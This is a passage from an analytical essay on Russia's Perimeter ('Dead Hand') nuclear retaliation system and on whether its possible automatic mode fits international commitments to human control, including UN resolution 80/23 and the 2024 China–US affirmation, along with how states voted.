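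His claim is also narrower than the headlines. He writes that the system is technically capable of automatic operation and that the leaders could select that mode, not that they have done so, that they plan to, or that the system stays in that mode in peacetime. TSN, a Ukrainian news outlet, likewise summarises the investigation as saying that the top leadership would first have to put the system into the required state when war was an immediate threat. Khalin led the modernisation only until 2010, so although he was still writing about the site in 2026, he may know less about how the Rocket Forces operate the finished post than about what his team designed.

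Colonel Y. Andreyev, a second retired officer, wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. This may be compatible with Khalin's statement in 2022 that experimental duty was still being prepared. The Insider's Russian edition distinguishes trial operation (*opytnaya ekspluatatsiya*) from experimental combat duty (*opytnoye boyevoye dezhurstvo*), so crews could have run the equipment on trial for years before it joined the duty roster. The dates then form a plausible sequence, with a decree in 2005, tests by 2010, heavy construction from 2018 and combat duty in 2023.

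This sequence also explains where the idea of a reactivation came from. Anyone who assumed that the bunker had been inactive would mistake the commissioning of a new control component in 2023 for the return of the whole system. But Andreyev's reported statement concerns when the site went on duty and doesn't corroborate what Khalin said about automatic mode.

### Podvig and Lewis on the upgrade

Podvig replied on 30 September 2026. He accepts that Russia has carried out a major upgrade at Kosvinsky and that it probably expanded the site's capabilities. He rejects the claim of a reactivation, because the chronology on the unit's poster shows that the post has been operating for some time. He sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian nuclear command have changed. He writes that the automatic mode Khalin describes "existed back in the 1980s as well".

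Podvig also thinks that the two modes differ little at a reserve post if the officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on. Whether such an officer exercises control depends on what the norm means by control, which the system's technical design can't settle. The modes do differ, however, because the officer can refuse to turn the key.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at Stanford University, told the investigators that Object 1335 houses the control system for Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which appears to be undergoing a large-scale modernisation. He attributes this to Russian worries about growing American capabilities, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. In Charter 97's summary, he adds that the Kremlin regards the site as stabilising, but that Russia's leaders feel insecure deep down and fear that the United States could do to Putin what it did to Iran's leader. Podvig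 says it is a misreading to see the project as a sign of "paranoia" or renewed fear of decapitation, because every nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

The dates support Podvig on Iran. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, also links the upgrade to the American use of bunker-busting bombs there. But the bombs were dropped in 2025 and the attack on Iran's leader came later, while the decree dates from 2005 and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. Recent events in Iran may explain why Russia values the bunker now, but not why it was built. The dates don't undermine Lewis's more general point, because Soviet leaders already feared decapitation in the 1970s and their successors may never have stopped.

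The two men disagree about motive and how much has changed, but neither offers independent evidence on whether an officer must still act. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that no document shows the Soviet system ever working in fully automatic mode. The only source for the claim that the modern system could do so is Khalin's statement.

### Podvig in 2006 and in 2026

Podvig's reply is hard to reconcile with something he wrote twenty years earlier. In 2006 a reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces quoted Wikipedia to him, and he answered that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The Insider repeated this sentence in 2026 as part of Podvig's case against the investigation, but in the same week Podvig wrote that an automatic capability had existed since the 1980s.

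Part of the conflict comes from the two senses of "Perimeter." In the 2006 exchange he used the name in the strict sense, for the radio link, which can't start anything on its own but may serve a command post that can. In 2026 he was describing those command posts, which produce the order.

However, Podvig also wrote in the 2006 post that the Soviet Union never built the automatic doomsday machine, which he identified with the Dead Hand. In 2026 he wrote that the wider arrangement could in principle run without human input after the preliminary command, and that this was "not that far" from the machine in Kubrick's film. Both statements concern the Dead Hand, so the distinction between the names doesn't reconcile them.

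One could still reconcile them by distinguishing a system built to be automatic, which the Soviet Union never had, from ordinary equipment that could have been switched to automatic operation. Podvig seems to have moved towards this view. In 2026 he cites Belyakov's paper as proof that the system "was not operated in automatic mode", which implies that it could have been. But in Podvig's own 2006 translation, Belyakov wants to "create" an automatic system. That wording suggests that the existing equipment could not simply be switched to automatic operation, so the paper supports the older statement better than the newer one.

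The rejection of the timer design doesn't settle whether a person must still release the order. That design would have launched the command missiles if no stop order arrived, without waiting for an explosion. Soviet planners could have rejected it as too dangerous and still built a post that reacted automatically when it had both lost contact and detected explosions.

Podvig's post gives a reason to think Perimeter could have launched without an officer in the 1980s, but it offers no document. If all the remaining conditions are instrument readings, an engineer can connect the instruments to the launch circuit and leave out the officer. This makes the capability plausible but doesn't prove that anyone installed the connection. Korobushin's interview is the nearest thing to direct testimony that someone did, with the weaknesses already described. Khalin's phrase describes the system after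 the upgrade, so it can't show what the system could do in 1985.

### How firm each claim is

Four points are well attested, because they rest on documents, on officials in a position to know or on several independent sources:

- Perimeter exists and was on duty in 2011, and nothing since suggests that Russia has retired it.
- Russia greatly enlarged Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024.
- The Soviet system normally left the release of the order to officers at a command post. Yarynich is the main witness, and Belyakov's paper supports him.
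- The Soviet leadership had not adopted a fully automatic system when Belyakov wrote in 1985.

Other claims depend on one insider each:

- The upgraded system can work in automatic mode (Khalin).
- Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023 (Andreyev).
- The system of the early 1990s could launch the surviving missiles even with every command centre destroyed (Korobushin).

On the following, no public source gives a reliable answer:

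- which mode Russia's leaders have chosen for a crisis, if they have chosen one;
- whether the preliminary command would itself start automatic mode, or whether somebody must select that mode separately;
- whether officers in the bunker could interrupt an automatic sequence once its conditions were met;
- whether other reserve posts, including the airborne ones, have the same capability;
- whether the Rocket Forces have ever exercised the system from the first sensor reading to a missile launch without a person releasing the order.

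## What the international texts on human control require

What states have promised partly determines whether an officer who turns a key when a red light comes on is exercising control. No treaty defines human control over nuclear weapons. The norm rests mainly on three texts, which differ in scope despite their similar wording. An undertaking that Britain, France and the United States gave in 2022 covers a series of actions. An affirmation by China and the United States in November 2024 covers a single decision. Resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, covers entire command systems.

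### The 2022 undertaking by Britain, France and the United States

The three Western nuclear powers promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. They renewed the promise in October 2025, when a French diplomat read France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) to a UN committee on behalf of all three. The American commitment therefore survived the change of president in January 2025.

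"Informing" extends the promise to events before the decision. If software classifies a satellite alarm as a massive attack and a president orders retaliation as a result, a human has made the decision. But the state has still broken its promise if the classification was critical to that decision and no human took part in classifying the alarm. "Executing" extends the promise to the steps that carry an order to the weapons.

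The undertaking doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so it applies equally to a neural network and to a relay from the 1980s. The word "critical" weakens it, because each of the three governments judges for itself which actions are critical and none has to disclose its judgment. "Involvement" is also vague, since it could mean approving each step or watching a screen while equipment performs it, although the governments promised control as well.

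### The China–US affirmation of 2024

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly later quoted these words in the context of military AI, but they apply with or without AI.

This promise is much narrower than the 2022 undertaking. A state could let one program assess the alarm and another transmit the launch order and still keep the promise, as long as a human made the decision in between. In practice, that human might know only what the first program had reported.

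The affirmation also leaves open when the human has to decide. A leader might decide minutes before the launch, after seeing evidence of an attack. Or he might approve a rule days earlier, under which equipment fires once certain conditions are met, and call that his decision. The ordinary meaning of the words favours the later moment, because someone who approves a rule hasn't yet decided to use nuclear weapons in the situation that later arises. But the wording doesn't exclude the earlier one, which matters for any arrangement meant, like Perimeter, to retaliate after the leaders are dead.

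The Western undertaking, the China–US affirmation and the General Assembly's text all use the verb "maintain". A government that promises to maintain control implicitly claims to have it already. That made the promises easy to give, because no government had to admit to a problem or change any equipment.

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025. The UN General Assembly record of the draft, dated 16 October, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Mexico presented the draft two weeks later to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Mexican delegate told members that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism.

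The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is less than two pages long, and most of its preamble concerns AI. The Assembly worries that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten their time to respond, especially at stages "such as decision to launch". It also mentions hallucinations, false outputs that an AI system presents as fact.

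The preamble also notes the China–US affirmation and quotes part of the 2022 undertaking, which it attributes only to France and Britain. It therefore presents four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), all but Russia, as having affirmed human control. The Assembly urges "other similar explicit declarations" without naming any state.

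The Assembly's central demand, in paragraph 1, is for "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

The word "including" normally introduces part of a larger group, so the systems that use AI are only some of the systems that humans must control. The demand therefore also covers systems without AI, such as older automation.

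The wording of paragraph 1 better fits the broader reading, in which the paragraph is not limited to AI. The drafters limited paragraph 2 to AI and could have done the same in paragraph 1. In paragraph 3 they again wrote about command, control and communications systems in general. A government could object that the title and nearly all of the preamble are about AI, and that paragraph 1 should be read in that light. Most delegates may also have had new technology in mind when they voted.

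Control over a *system* is a broader and vaguer phrase than control over a decision. It takes in sensors, cables and transmitters, and engineers who can repair, monitor and switch off a piece of equipment control it in one sense, even if it would act by itself once somebody had armed it. The Assembly doesn't define control or oversight, or say at which point in a launch sequence a person must be able to intervene. Switzerland voted for the resolution, but the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records its delegate complaining afterwards that the text doesn't consider what is specific to human control in the nuclear field. Russia, which voted against the resolution, also objected to the lack of an agreed definition.

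In paragraph 2, the Assembly asks nuclear-weapon states that haven't done so to adopt and publish policies on systems that integrate AI. The policies should affirm that such systems will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

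Whether paragraph 2 covers a given machine depends on what counts as AI, which the resolution doesn't define. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, take AI in nuclear command to mean systems trained on large datasets, rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. On that definition, a circuit that compares sensor readings with fixed thresholds falls outside paragraph 2, even if it could fire missiles without human help. This is odd, because paragraph 2 is the resolution's only explicit statement that machines must not start nuclear use on their own, and it would exempt the simplest kind of machine that could do so. Paragraph 1 would still apply to that circuit.

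"Initiate decisions" is a strange phrase, since people usually make decisions and initiate launches. The Assembly probably meant that a machine must not start the use of nuclear weapons by itself, which is the danger that most concerns it in the preamble. Read broadly, the phrase would also cover any automatic alarm that prompts leaders to confer, but the Assembly can hardly have meant to rule out alarms.

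It is also unclear which countries paragraph 2 addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon State" is a legal term for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, the request doesn't extend to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Paragraph 1 names no addressee, so it applies to anyone who has the weapons.

In **paragraph 3**, the Assembly calls on states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in regional forums. In **paragraph 4**, it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

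The table compares the texts. Paragraph 4 is missing because it is purely procedural.

| Text | What humans must control | What humans must do | When | Is AI a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, French and American undertaking, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Exercise control and be involved | Before, during and after the decision | No |
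| China–US affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Exercise control | At the decision, with no limit on how early it may come | No, though the setting was military AI |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Exercise control and oversight | At all times until nuclear weapons are eliminated | No; AI systems are "included" |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 | Such systems when they integrate AI | Publish policies that guarantee control and oversight and rule out autonomous initiation | At all times, and particularly when a decision on use begins | Yes |
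| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 3 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Agree on shared understandings and measures to ensure control and oversight | No deadline | No |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a president decides to retaliate based on an assessment that no person has checked, his state has kept to the China–US affirmation but probably not to the 2022 undertaking. Whether it has complied with paragraph 1 might depend on whether the staff who run the warning system count as overseeing it.

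### How states voted

Reaching Critical Will's newsletter *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions in the First Committee's vote on 31 October 2025. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic had not voted against it in committee. About 61 percent of the Assembly's 193 members voted in favour, and 22 didn't vote.

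None of the 118 states that supported the resolution has its own nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States and Russia, which both voted against it, hold 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

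China and Pakistan, which abstained, also had objections to the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they disclose about them.

### Why Britain, France and the United States voted no

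The one reason the three governments give in their joint statement for not supporting the draft is that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then renew their commitment to human control. Their vote therefore doesn't show that they reject the norm, at least in the form they had already accepted.

The preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, not for improving how a military runs weapons it intends to keep. The Assembly notes that AI could help to verify that states have given up their weapons and to make the process more transparent.

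*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, quotes two American commanders making that case. In October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. In March 2026 the current commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command. Kimball warns that the speed these tools allow could endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. Neither commander was explaining the UN vote, but a government already using AI in its nuclear command has an obvious reason to dislike a text that treats it mainly as a hazard.

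Still, the complaint about benefits can't be the whole explanation, because other countries shared it and didn't oppose the resolution. Australia, a US ally, wanted more balance and more about the opportunities of AI, but voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, another US ally, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

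The difference in scope may have mattered more. Britain, France and the United States had promised human control over critical actions, and they decide which actions are critical. The Assembly demands control over whole systems in resolution 80/23 and asks nuclear-weapon states to publish how they ensure it. A government could sincerely accept the narrower promise and still resist the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive, that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. Both explanations are plausible, but neither appears in the joint statement.

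The United States raised a broader objection to a different resolution from the same session, on military AI in general. Its *Explanation of vote* on that text said that the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* attributes the American vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. That may be right about the United States, but it doesn't explain the British and French votes on nuclear command, because neither country opposed the military AI resolution or abstained on it. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

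The three governments may also have opposed the text partly out of habit, since their joint statement lists five other nuclear drafts that they had been unable to support. Mexico had tried to persuade them to support the text. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had become much less ambitious during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

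### Whether any of this binds

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can generally only recommend action to states, so neither "urges" nor "demands" is legally binding here, although "demands" is stronger diplomatic language. The Assembly does have authority over its own business, so the paragraph with the most direct effect is paragraph 4, which put the subject on the next session's agenda.

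The 2022 undertaking and the China–US affirmation are political declarations and are not legally binding. Neither they nor resolution 80/23 provide for inspections, so these texts alone give other countries no way to check whether a person must act before a missile leaves its silo.

A treaty is legally binding, but usually only on the states that join it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for instance, had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

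Non-binding texts could eventually matter in law in one other way, by contributing to customary international law. Customary law applies to states without a treaty and grows out of general practice that states follow because they believe they are obliged to. Assembly resolutions can serve as evidence of that belief. Britain, France and the United States evidently take this possibility seriously, since in their joint statement they reject any argument that the prohibition treaty contributes to customary law.

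Resolution 80/23 would be poor evidence of such a rule. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of General Assembly resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons as illegal did not establish a customary rule. One reason was that many states had voted against them or abstained. Fifty-three states voted against resolution 80/23 or abstained, including every nuclear-armed state.

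Mennesson and Harjani nevertheless see the resolution as a significant step, because it gives later negotiations a common reference and a regular place on the agenda. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, is less enthusiastic and describes the resolution as a cautious move that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. Since the resolution has no legal force, a good test of its significance is whether governments took it further in the year after they adopted it.

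### What followed in 2026

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was an early opportunity to raise the issue at the kind of meeting paragraph 3 refers to. The treaty's parties hold these conferences roughly every five years. RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal at the opening that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons.

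On 22 May, after four weeks, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that the parties couldn't agree on a final document, their third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The conference's failure isn't evidence that the parties rejected human control, because they were also divided over Iran, North Korea and the arsenals of the great powers, and as the talks ended nobody outside the room knew exactly why they had failed.

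Governments gathered in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security. The General Assembly had arranged it through the resolution on military AI that the United States and Russia opposed. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion was about conventional war, including the American targeting system Maven. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

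The participants did not agree on what to do. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Most participants wanted further consultations, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that governments prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

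A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, also takes place outside the UN. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, a report on the First Committee's autumn debate, says the next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. In the same debate the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for human control over military AI. The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain.

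India, which had abstained on resolution 80/23, made the clearest new statement on nuclear command. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the First Committee that the use of AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes him as endorsing the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This principle is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 and has the same limits. It requires a human decision but doesn't specify how early the human may make it, or how much a machine may do before and after that decision.

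## What Russia has said and declined to say

Russia, Britain, France and the United States all voted against resolution 80/23. When explaining their votes, the other three renewed their promise of human control, but Russia's delegate neither made such a promise nor rejected human control. Since governments with different positions cast the same vote, Russia's stated reasons are better evidence of its position than its vote.

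### The explanation of vote

Russia's delegate spoke in the First Committee on 30 October 2025, the day before the committee voted. The United Nations' English transcript of the speech is software-generated and unofficial, so its general meaning is more reliable than its exact wording.

The delegate first said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from "the broader context of strategic stability". Diplomats use "strategic stability" to mean that no nuclear power has a good reason to strike first. Russia usually counts missile defences and long-range conventional weapons among the things that affect it. The delegate didn't explain the link with command systems. But a country that fears a decapitating strike might well want limits on the weapons that could carry it out before accepting limits on how its command system may respond.

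The delegate also called these issues "extremely sensitive" and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss them. That would give a smaller role to every state that later supported the resolution.

Finally, the delegate called the resolution premature because governments hadn't agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean. Until they did, any commitment would be "speculative" and open to different interpretations.

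This is the best of the objections, since none of the three main texts specifies exactly what a person must be able to do. But it is a weak reason to vote against the resolution, because in paragraph 3 the Assembly asks states to work out the common understandings that the delegate complained were missing. The lack of an agreed definition of AI also matters little to the central promise, since China and the United States could make theirs without one.

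The delegate said nothing about Russia's own practice, neither mentioning Perimeter nor giving even a general assurance that a person would decide on a launch. The delegate had to cover three draft resolutions within the committee's five-minute limit, but such an assurance takes one sentence, and there was time to urge other countries to vote against the text.

### Vorontsov on the forms of human control

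Russia had said more about human control three days earlier, in a debate that covered military AI in general. Konstantin Vorontsov spoke as deputy head of the Russian delegation; he was also deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), he called human control over AI weapons an "important limitation". He added that each state should choose its own forms of control and that "direct control should not be the only option".

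He didn't list the other options, but he mentioned the limits that apply to a person who plans an operation and draws up scenarios for using such weapons. For example, an officer might choose a drone's area, hours and type of target, then let it find and attack targets within those limits. The officer would control the attack in advance without approving each strike.

If Russia took this idea into a negotiation on nuclear command, a president's preliminary command could count as human control even if equipment did everything afterwards. That definition would allow the Dead Hand arrangement. Vorontsov didn't make this argument. He was speaking about weapons that use AI, and the older parts of Perimeter may contain nothing he would call AI.

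Vorontsov saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI weapons. He argued that the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and provides for legal reviews of new weapons. He also said that AI weapons can be more accurate than human operators, and that appeals to humanity or public conscience could not by themselves justify new limits. Australia made such an appeal when explaining its vote for resolution 80/23. Its delegate recalled that the country's foreign minister wanted "human judgment and human conscience" to constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons.

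The two Russian statements are hard to reconcile. The delegate who explained the vote complained that human control has no agreed meaning, while Vorontsov wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A very broad definition could satisfy both, but it would also allow the different interpretations the delegate had warned about.

Vorontsov referred listeners to a longer paper Russia had submitted for the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI. He also indicated why Russia would vote against the General Assembly's resolution on that subject. He wanted to avoid duplicating discussions already under way elsewhere, and the resolution arranged a new three-day meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026. The Arms Control Association lists only four other opponents in committee: Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States.

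### Whether Russia has made any promise

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, said publicly that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, and especially a joint statement by the five nuclear powers. China and the United States affirmed human control together six months later. Neither of the Russian statements from October 2025 mentions Dean's appeal.

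Russia had very probably made no formal public undertaking on human control of nuclear launch by 1 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. The best evidence comes from the states that wanted one. The resolution's preamble cites no Russian declaration, and Australia's delegate, who welcomed the commitments of the other four recognised nuclear powers, did not mention one. Mexico and the other sponsors wanted the nuclear powers' support and would have had every reason to quote a Russian declaration if they had known of one. Russia's delegate would also have had good reason to mention it while defending a vote against the text.

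There is much less evidence for the following year. The NPT Review Conference in spring 2026 produced no agreed document that could have recorded a commitment, although Russia could have made a commitment separately. It is unclear whether the First Committee voted on a successor to resolution 80/23 that autumn. Russia voted against a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which passed by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). That resolution is about disarmament, so the vote does not show Russia's position on human control.

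Russia has made at least two official statements that come close to promising human control over launch. One is in the nuclear doctrine that President Putin approved on 19 November 2024, three days after the China–US affirmation. Like the 2020 version, it states that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which, taken literally, means that a human decides.

But the sentence settles who in Russia has the authority, without addressing the roles of people and machines. It is also national policy, which a president can change by decree, rather than a commitment to other countries. Most importantly for Perimeter, it doesn't explain how the rule applies after the president's death. If officers in a reserve post then release a launch order, either the president made the decision earlier, by sending the preliminary command, or someone else is making it. The first interpretation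 is consistent with the rule only if permission to retaliate counts as the decision itself.

In the other statement, from January 2022, Russia joined Britain, China, France and the United States in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Each government also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. This covers accidents and launches by officers acting without permission. It doesn't clearly cover retaliation that leaders have enabled in advance, because they could say they had authorised and intended it. Russia could therefore choose automatic mode and still keep this promise.

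### Russia's preferred forum in Geneva

In October 2025 Vorontsov had said that the best forum for discussing military AI was a group of government experts in Geneva that works on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human involvement. The group is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Vorontsov said that Russia expected substantive results from the group by the end of 2026.

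The parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported on 20 November that Russia was holding up the talks, while campaigners warned that the world was approaching an "Oppenheimer moment". The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

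The parties agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, and the compromise leaves open whether the accord will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch and other critics saw it as a postponement.

Russia didn't cause this outcome alone, since two other major arms producers also opposed binding rules. But Russia slowed the Geneva proceedings when the experts' work came up for decision, which makes it harder to accept that it voted against the UN texts only because better work was under way there. The Geneva talks also couldn't have settled the nuclear question, because the convention covers conventional weapons.

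### Possible reasons for Russia's reticence

Russia's vote on resolution 80/23 doesn't establish that the country is protecting Perimeter. The United States, Britain and France voted the same way, and so did Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani see the overall pattern, at least on the surface, as the familiar divide between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them.

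A government that wanted to protect Perimeter would resist any text that, like paragraph 1 of the resolution, covered older automation. It would also want a definition of human control that let leaders consent in advance. Vorontsov's remarks about indirect control fit this. However, Russia also voted against the resolution on military AI in general, and it must have had reasons unrelated to Perimeter for doing so.

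Russia could also keep Perimeter and still make a promise as narrow as the China–US affirmation, because that affirmation allows a decision made in advance. A Russian offer to accept human control except for retaliation after the leaders' deaths would be much stronger evidence that Perimeter is the obstacle. Neither of the October 2025 statements contains such an offer.

General secrecy explains why the delegate called the subject extremely sensitive, and it would also explain why Russia disliked a request to publish its policies. But a promise that a human will decide would reveal very little, and Russian doctrine already names the president as the decision-maker. China is also secretive about its nuclear forces. At the same First Committee meeting, its delegate objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and defended each country's right to decide what to disclose. Yet a year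 earlier, China had joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

**Objection to the UN as a forum** fits only part of Russia's conduct. Vorontsov was willing to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body open to all member states, and he criticised "summits" held without most countries, including Russia. On nuclear command, however, the delegate wanted discussion mainly among the few states that have nuclear weapons. Russia therefore doesn't object to the UN as such, and it doesn't consistently insist that every country take part.

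Russia can block a text in the Disarmament Commission and the Geneva expert group, which both work by consensus, but in the First Committee a majority can adopt one over its objection. Yet Russia uses majority votes when it expects to win them. In November 2026 it put its own resolution on AI governance to the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reports that 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained. That was 39 fewer votes in favour than resolution 80/23 received. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, complained that Western countries were trying to delay important decisions.

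That resolution excluded military uses, so Russia seems to object specifically to majority votes that set expectations about weapons. That objection doesn't explain why Russia hasn't taken up the American suggestion of a statement by the five nuclear powers. Such a statement would avoid a majority vote and would keep the discussion among nuclear-armed states, which Russia's delegate said was preferable.

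Russia's reluctance to give Washington a diplomatic success could explain its refusal to answer Dean's appeal. Relations were very bad in 2024, and a Russian statement would have looked like agreement to an American request. But this reluctance does not explain the 2025 vote well, because Mexico wrote the resolution and the United States opposed it. Russia could have embarrassed Washington and presented itself as the more responsible power by voting in favour, yet it voted with the United States.

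Hostility between the two governments still matters. On 3 November 2025, three days after the committee vote, the American delegate accused Russia and China of failing to engage in meaningful arms control. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also complained that Russia had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater weapon, while the committee was in session. Russia might therefore want something in return for a promise. This would fit its insistence on treating AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability, which could let it bargain over American missile defences, for example.

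The reason Russia gave, that commitments without agreed definitions are speculative, is close to doubt that a declaration means anything. Other governments share some of that doubt. In the same speech on 3 November, the American delegate said that disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements". Russia may also see little value in Western promises that it can't check.

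If this were the main reason, though, Russia would probably prefer precise and binding rules. But Klare reported that it opposed binding measures on military AI at the UN meeting in June 2026, and it did so again in the November talks on autonomous weapons. It had also joined the five-power declaration of January 2022, which has no definitions or inspections. And if Russia considers declarations empty, it would lose little by making one.

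A general reluctance to accept limits on military technology fits more of Russia's conduct than any of these explanations. It would explain both votes in 2025, Vorontsov's view that existing law is enough, his wish to leave the forms of control to each state, and Russia's opposition in Geneva to binding rules. Much of this also applies to the United States, which has nevertheless promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

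It is unclear why Russia has not made a similar promise, since doing so would place few practical limits on it. Moscow may want to keep automatic retaliation available without having to defend it, or it may be holding back the promise until it can trade it for something. Perimeter would be central to Russia's position in the first case and almost irrelevant in the second. Nothing that Russia's diplomats said in October 2025 favours either explanation.

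## Whether semi-automated retaliation breaches the norm

The case against Russia has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The norm requires a human decision before anyone uses nuclear weapons.
2. Once Russia's leaders have enabled it, the Dead Hand arrangement can cause a launch without such a decision.
3. Russia is subject to the norm.
4. Russia therefore breaches the norm.

The argument looks sound only if "decision" means different things in its two premises. If a president who consents to retaliation in advance has thereby decided to use nuclear weapons, every launch through the arrangement follows a human decision, and the second premise is false. If a decision has to be a judgement about the attack that has actually happened, the second premise is true of automatic mode, but the first premise then states a stricter commitment than governments clearly made when they promised human control.

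The conclusion is also too strong. In peacetime the combat systems can't carry out a launch order, and a bunker that could run without its officers doesn't remove human control while it is switched off. Russia would breach the norm, at the earliest, when its leaders enabled automatic mode, and only Khalin, a retired general, attests that the upgraded system has that mode. A critic can fairly say that no state would build such a mode without some thought of using it, but Russia might never use it.

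### Fixed conditions and artificial intelligence

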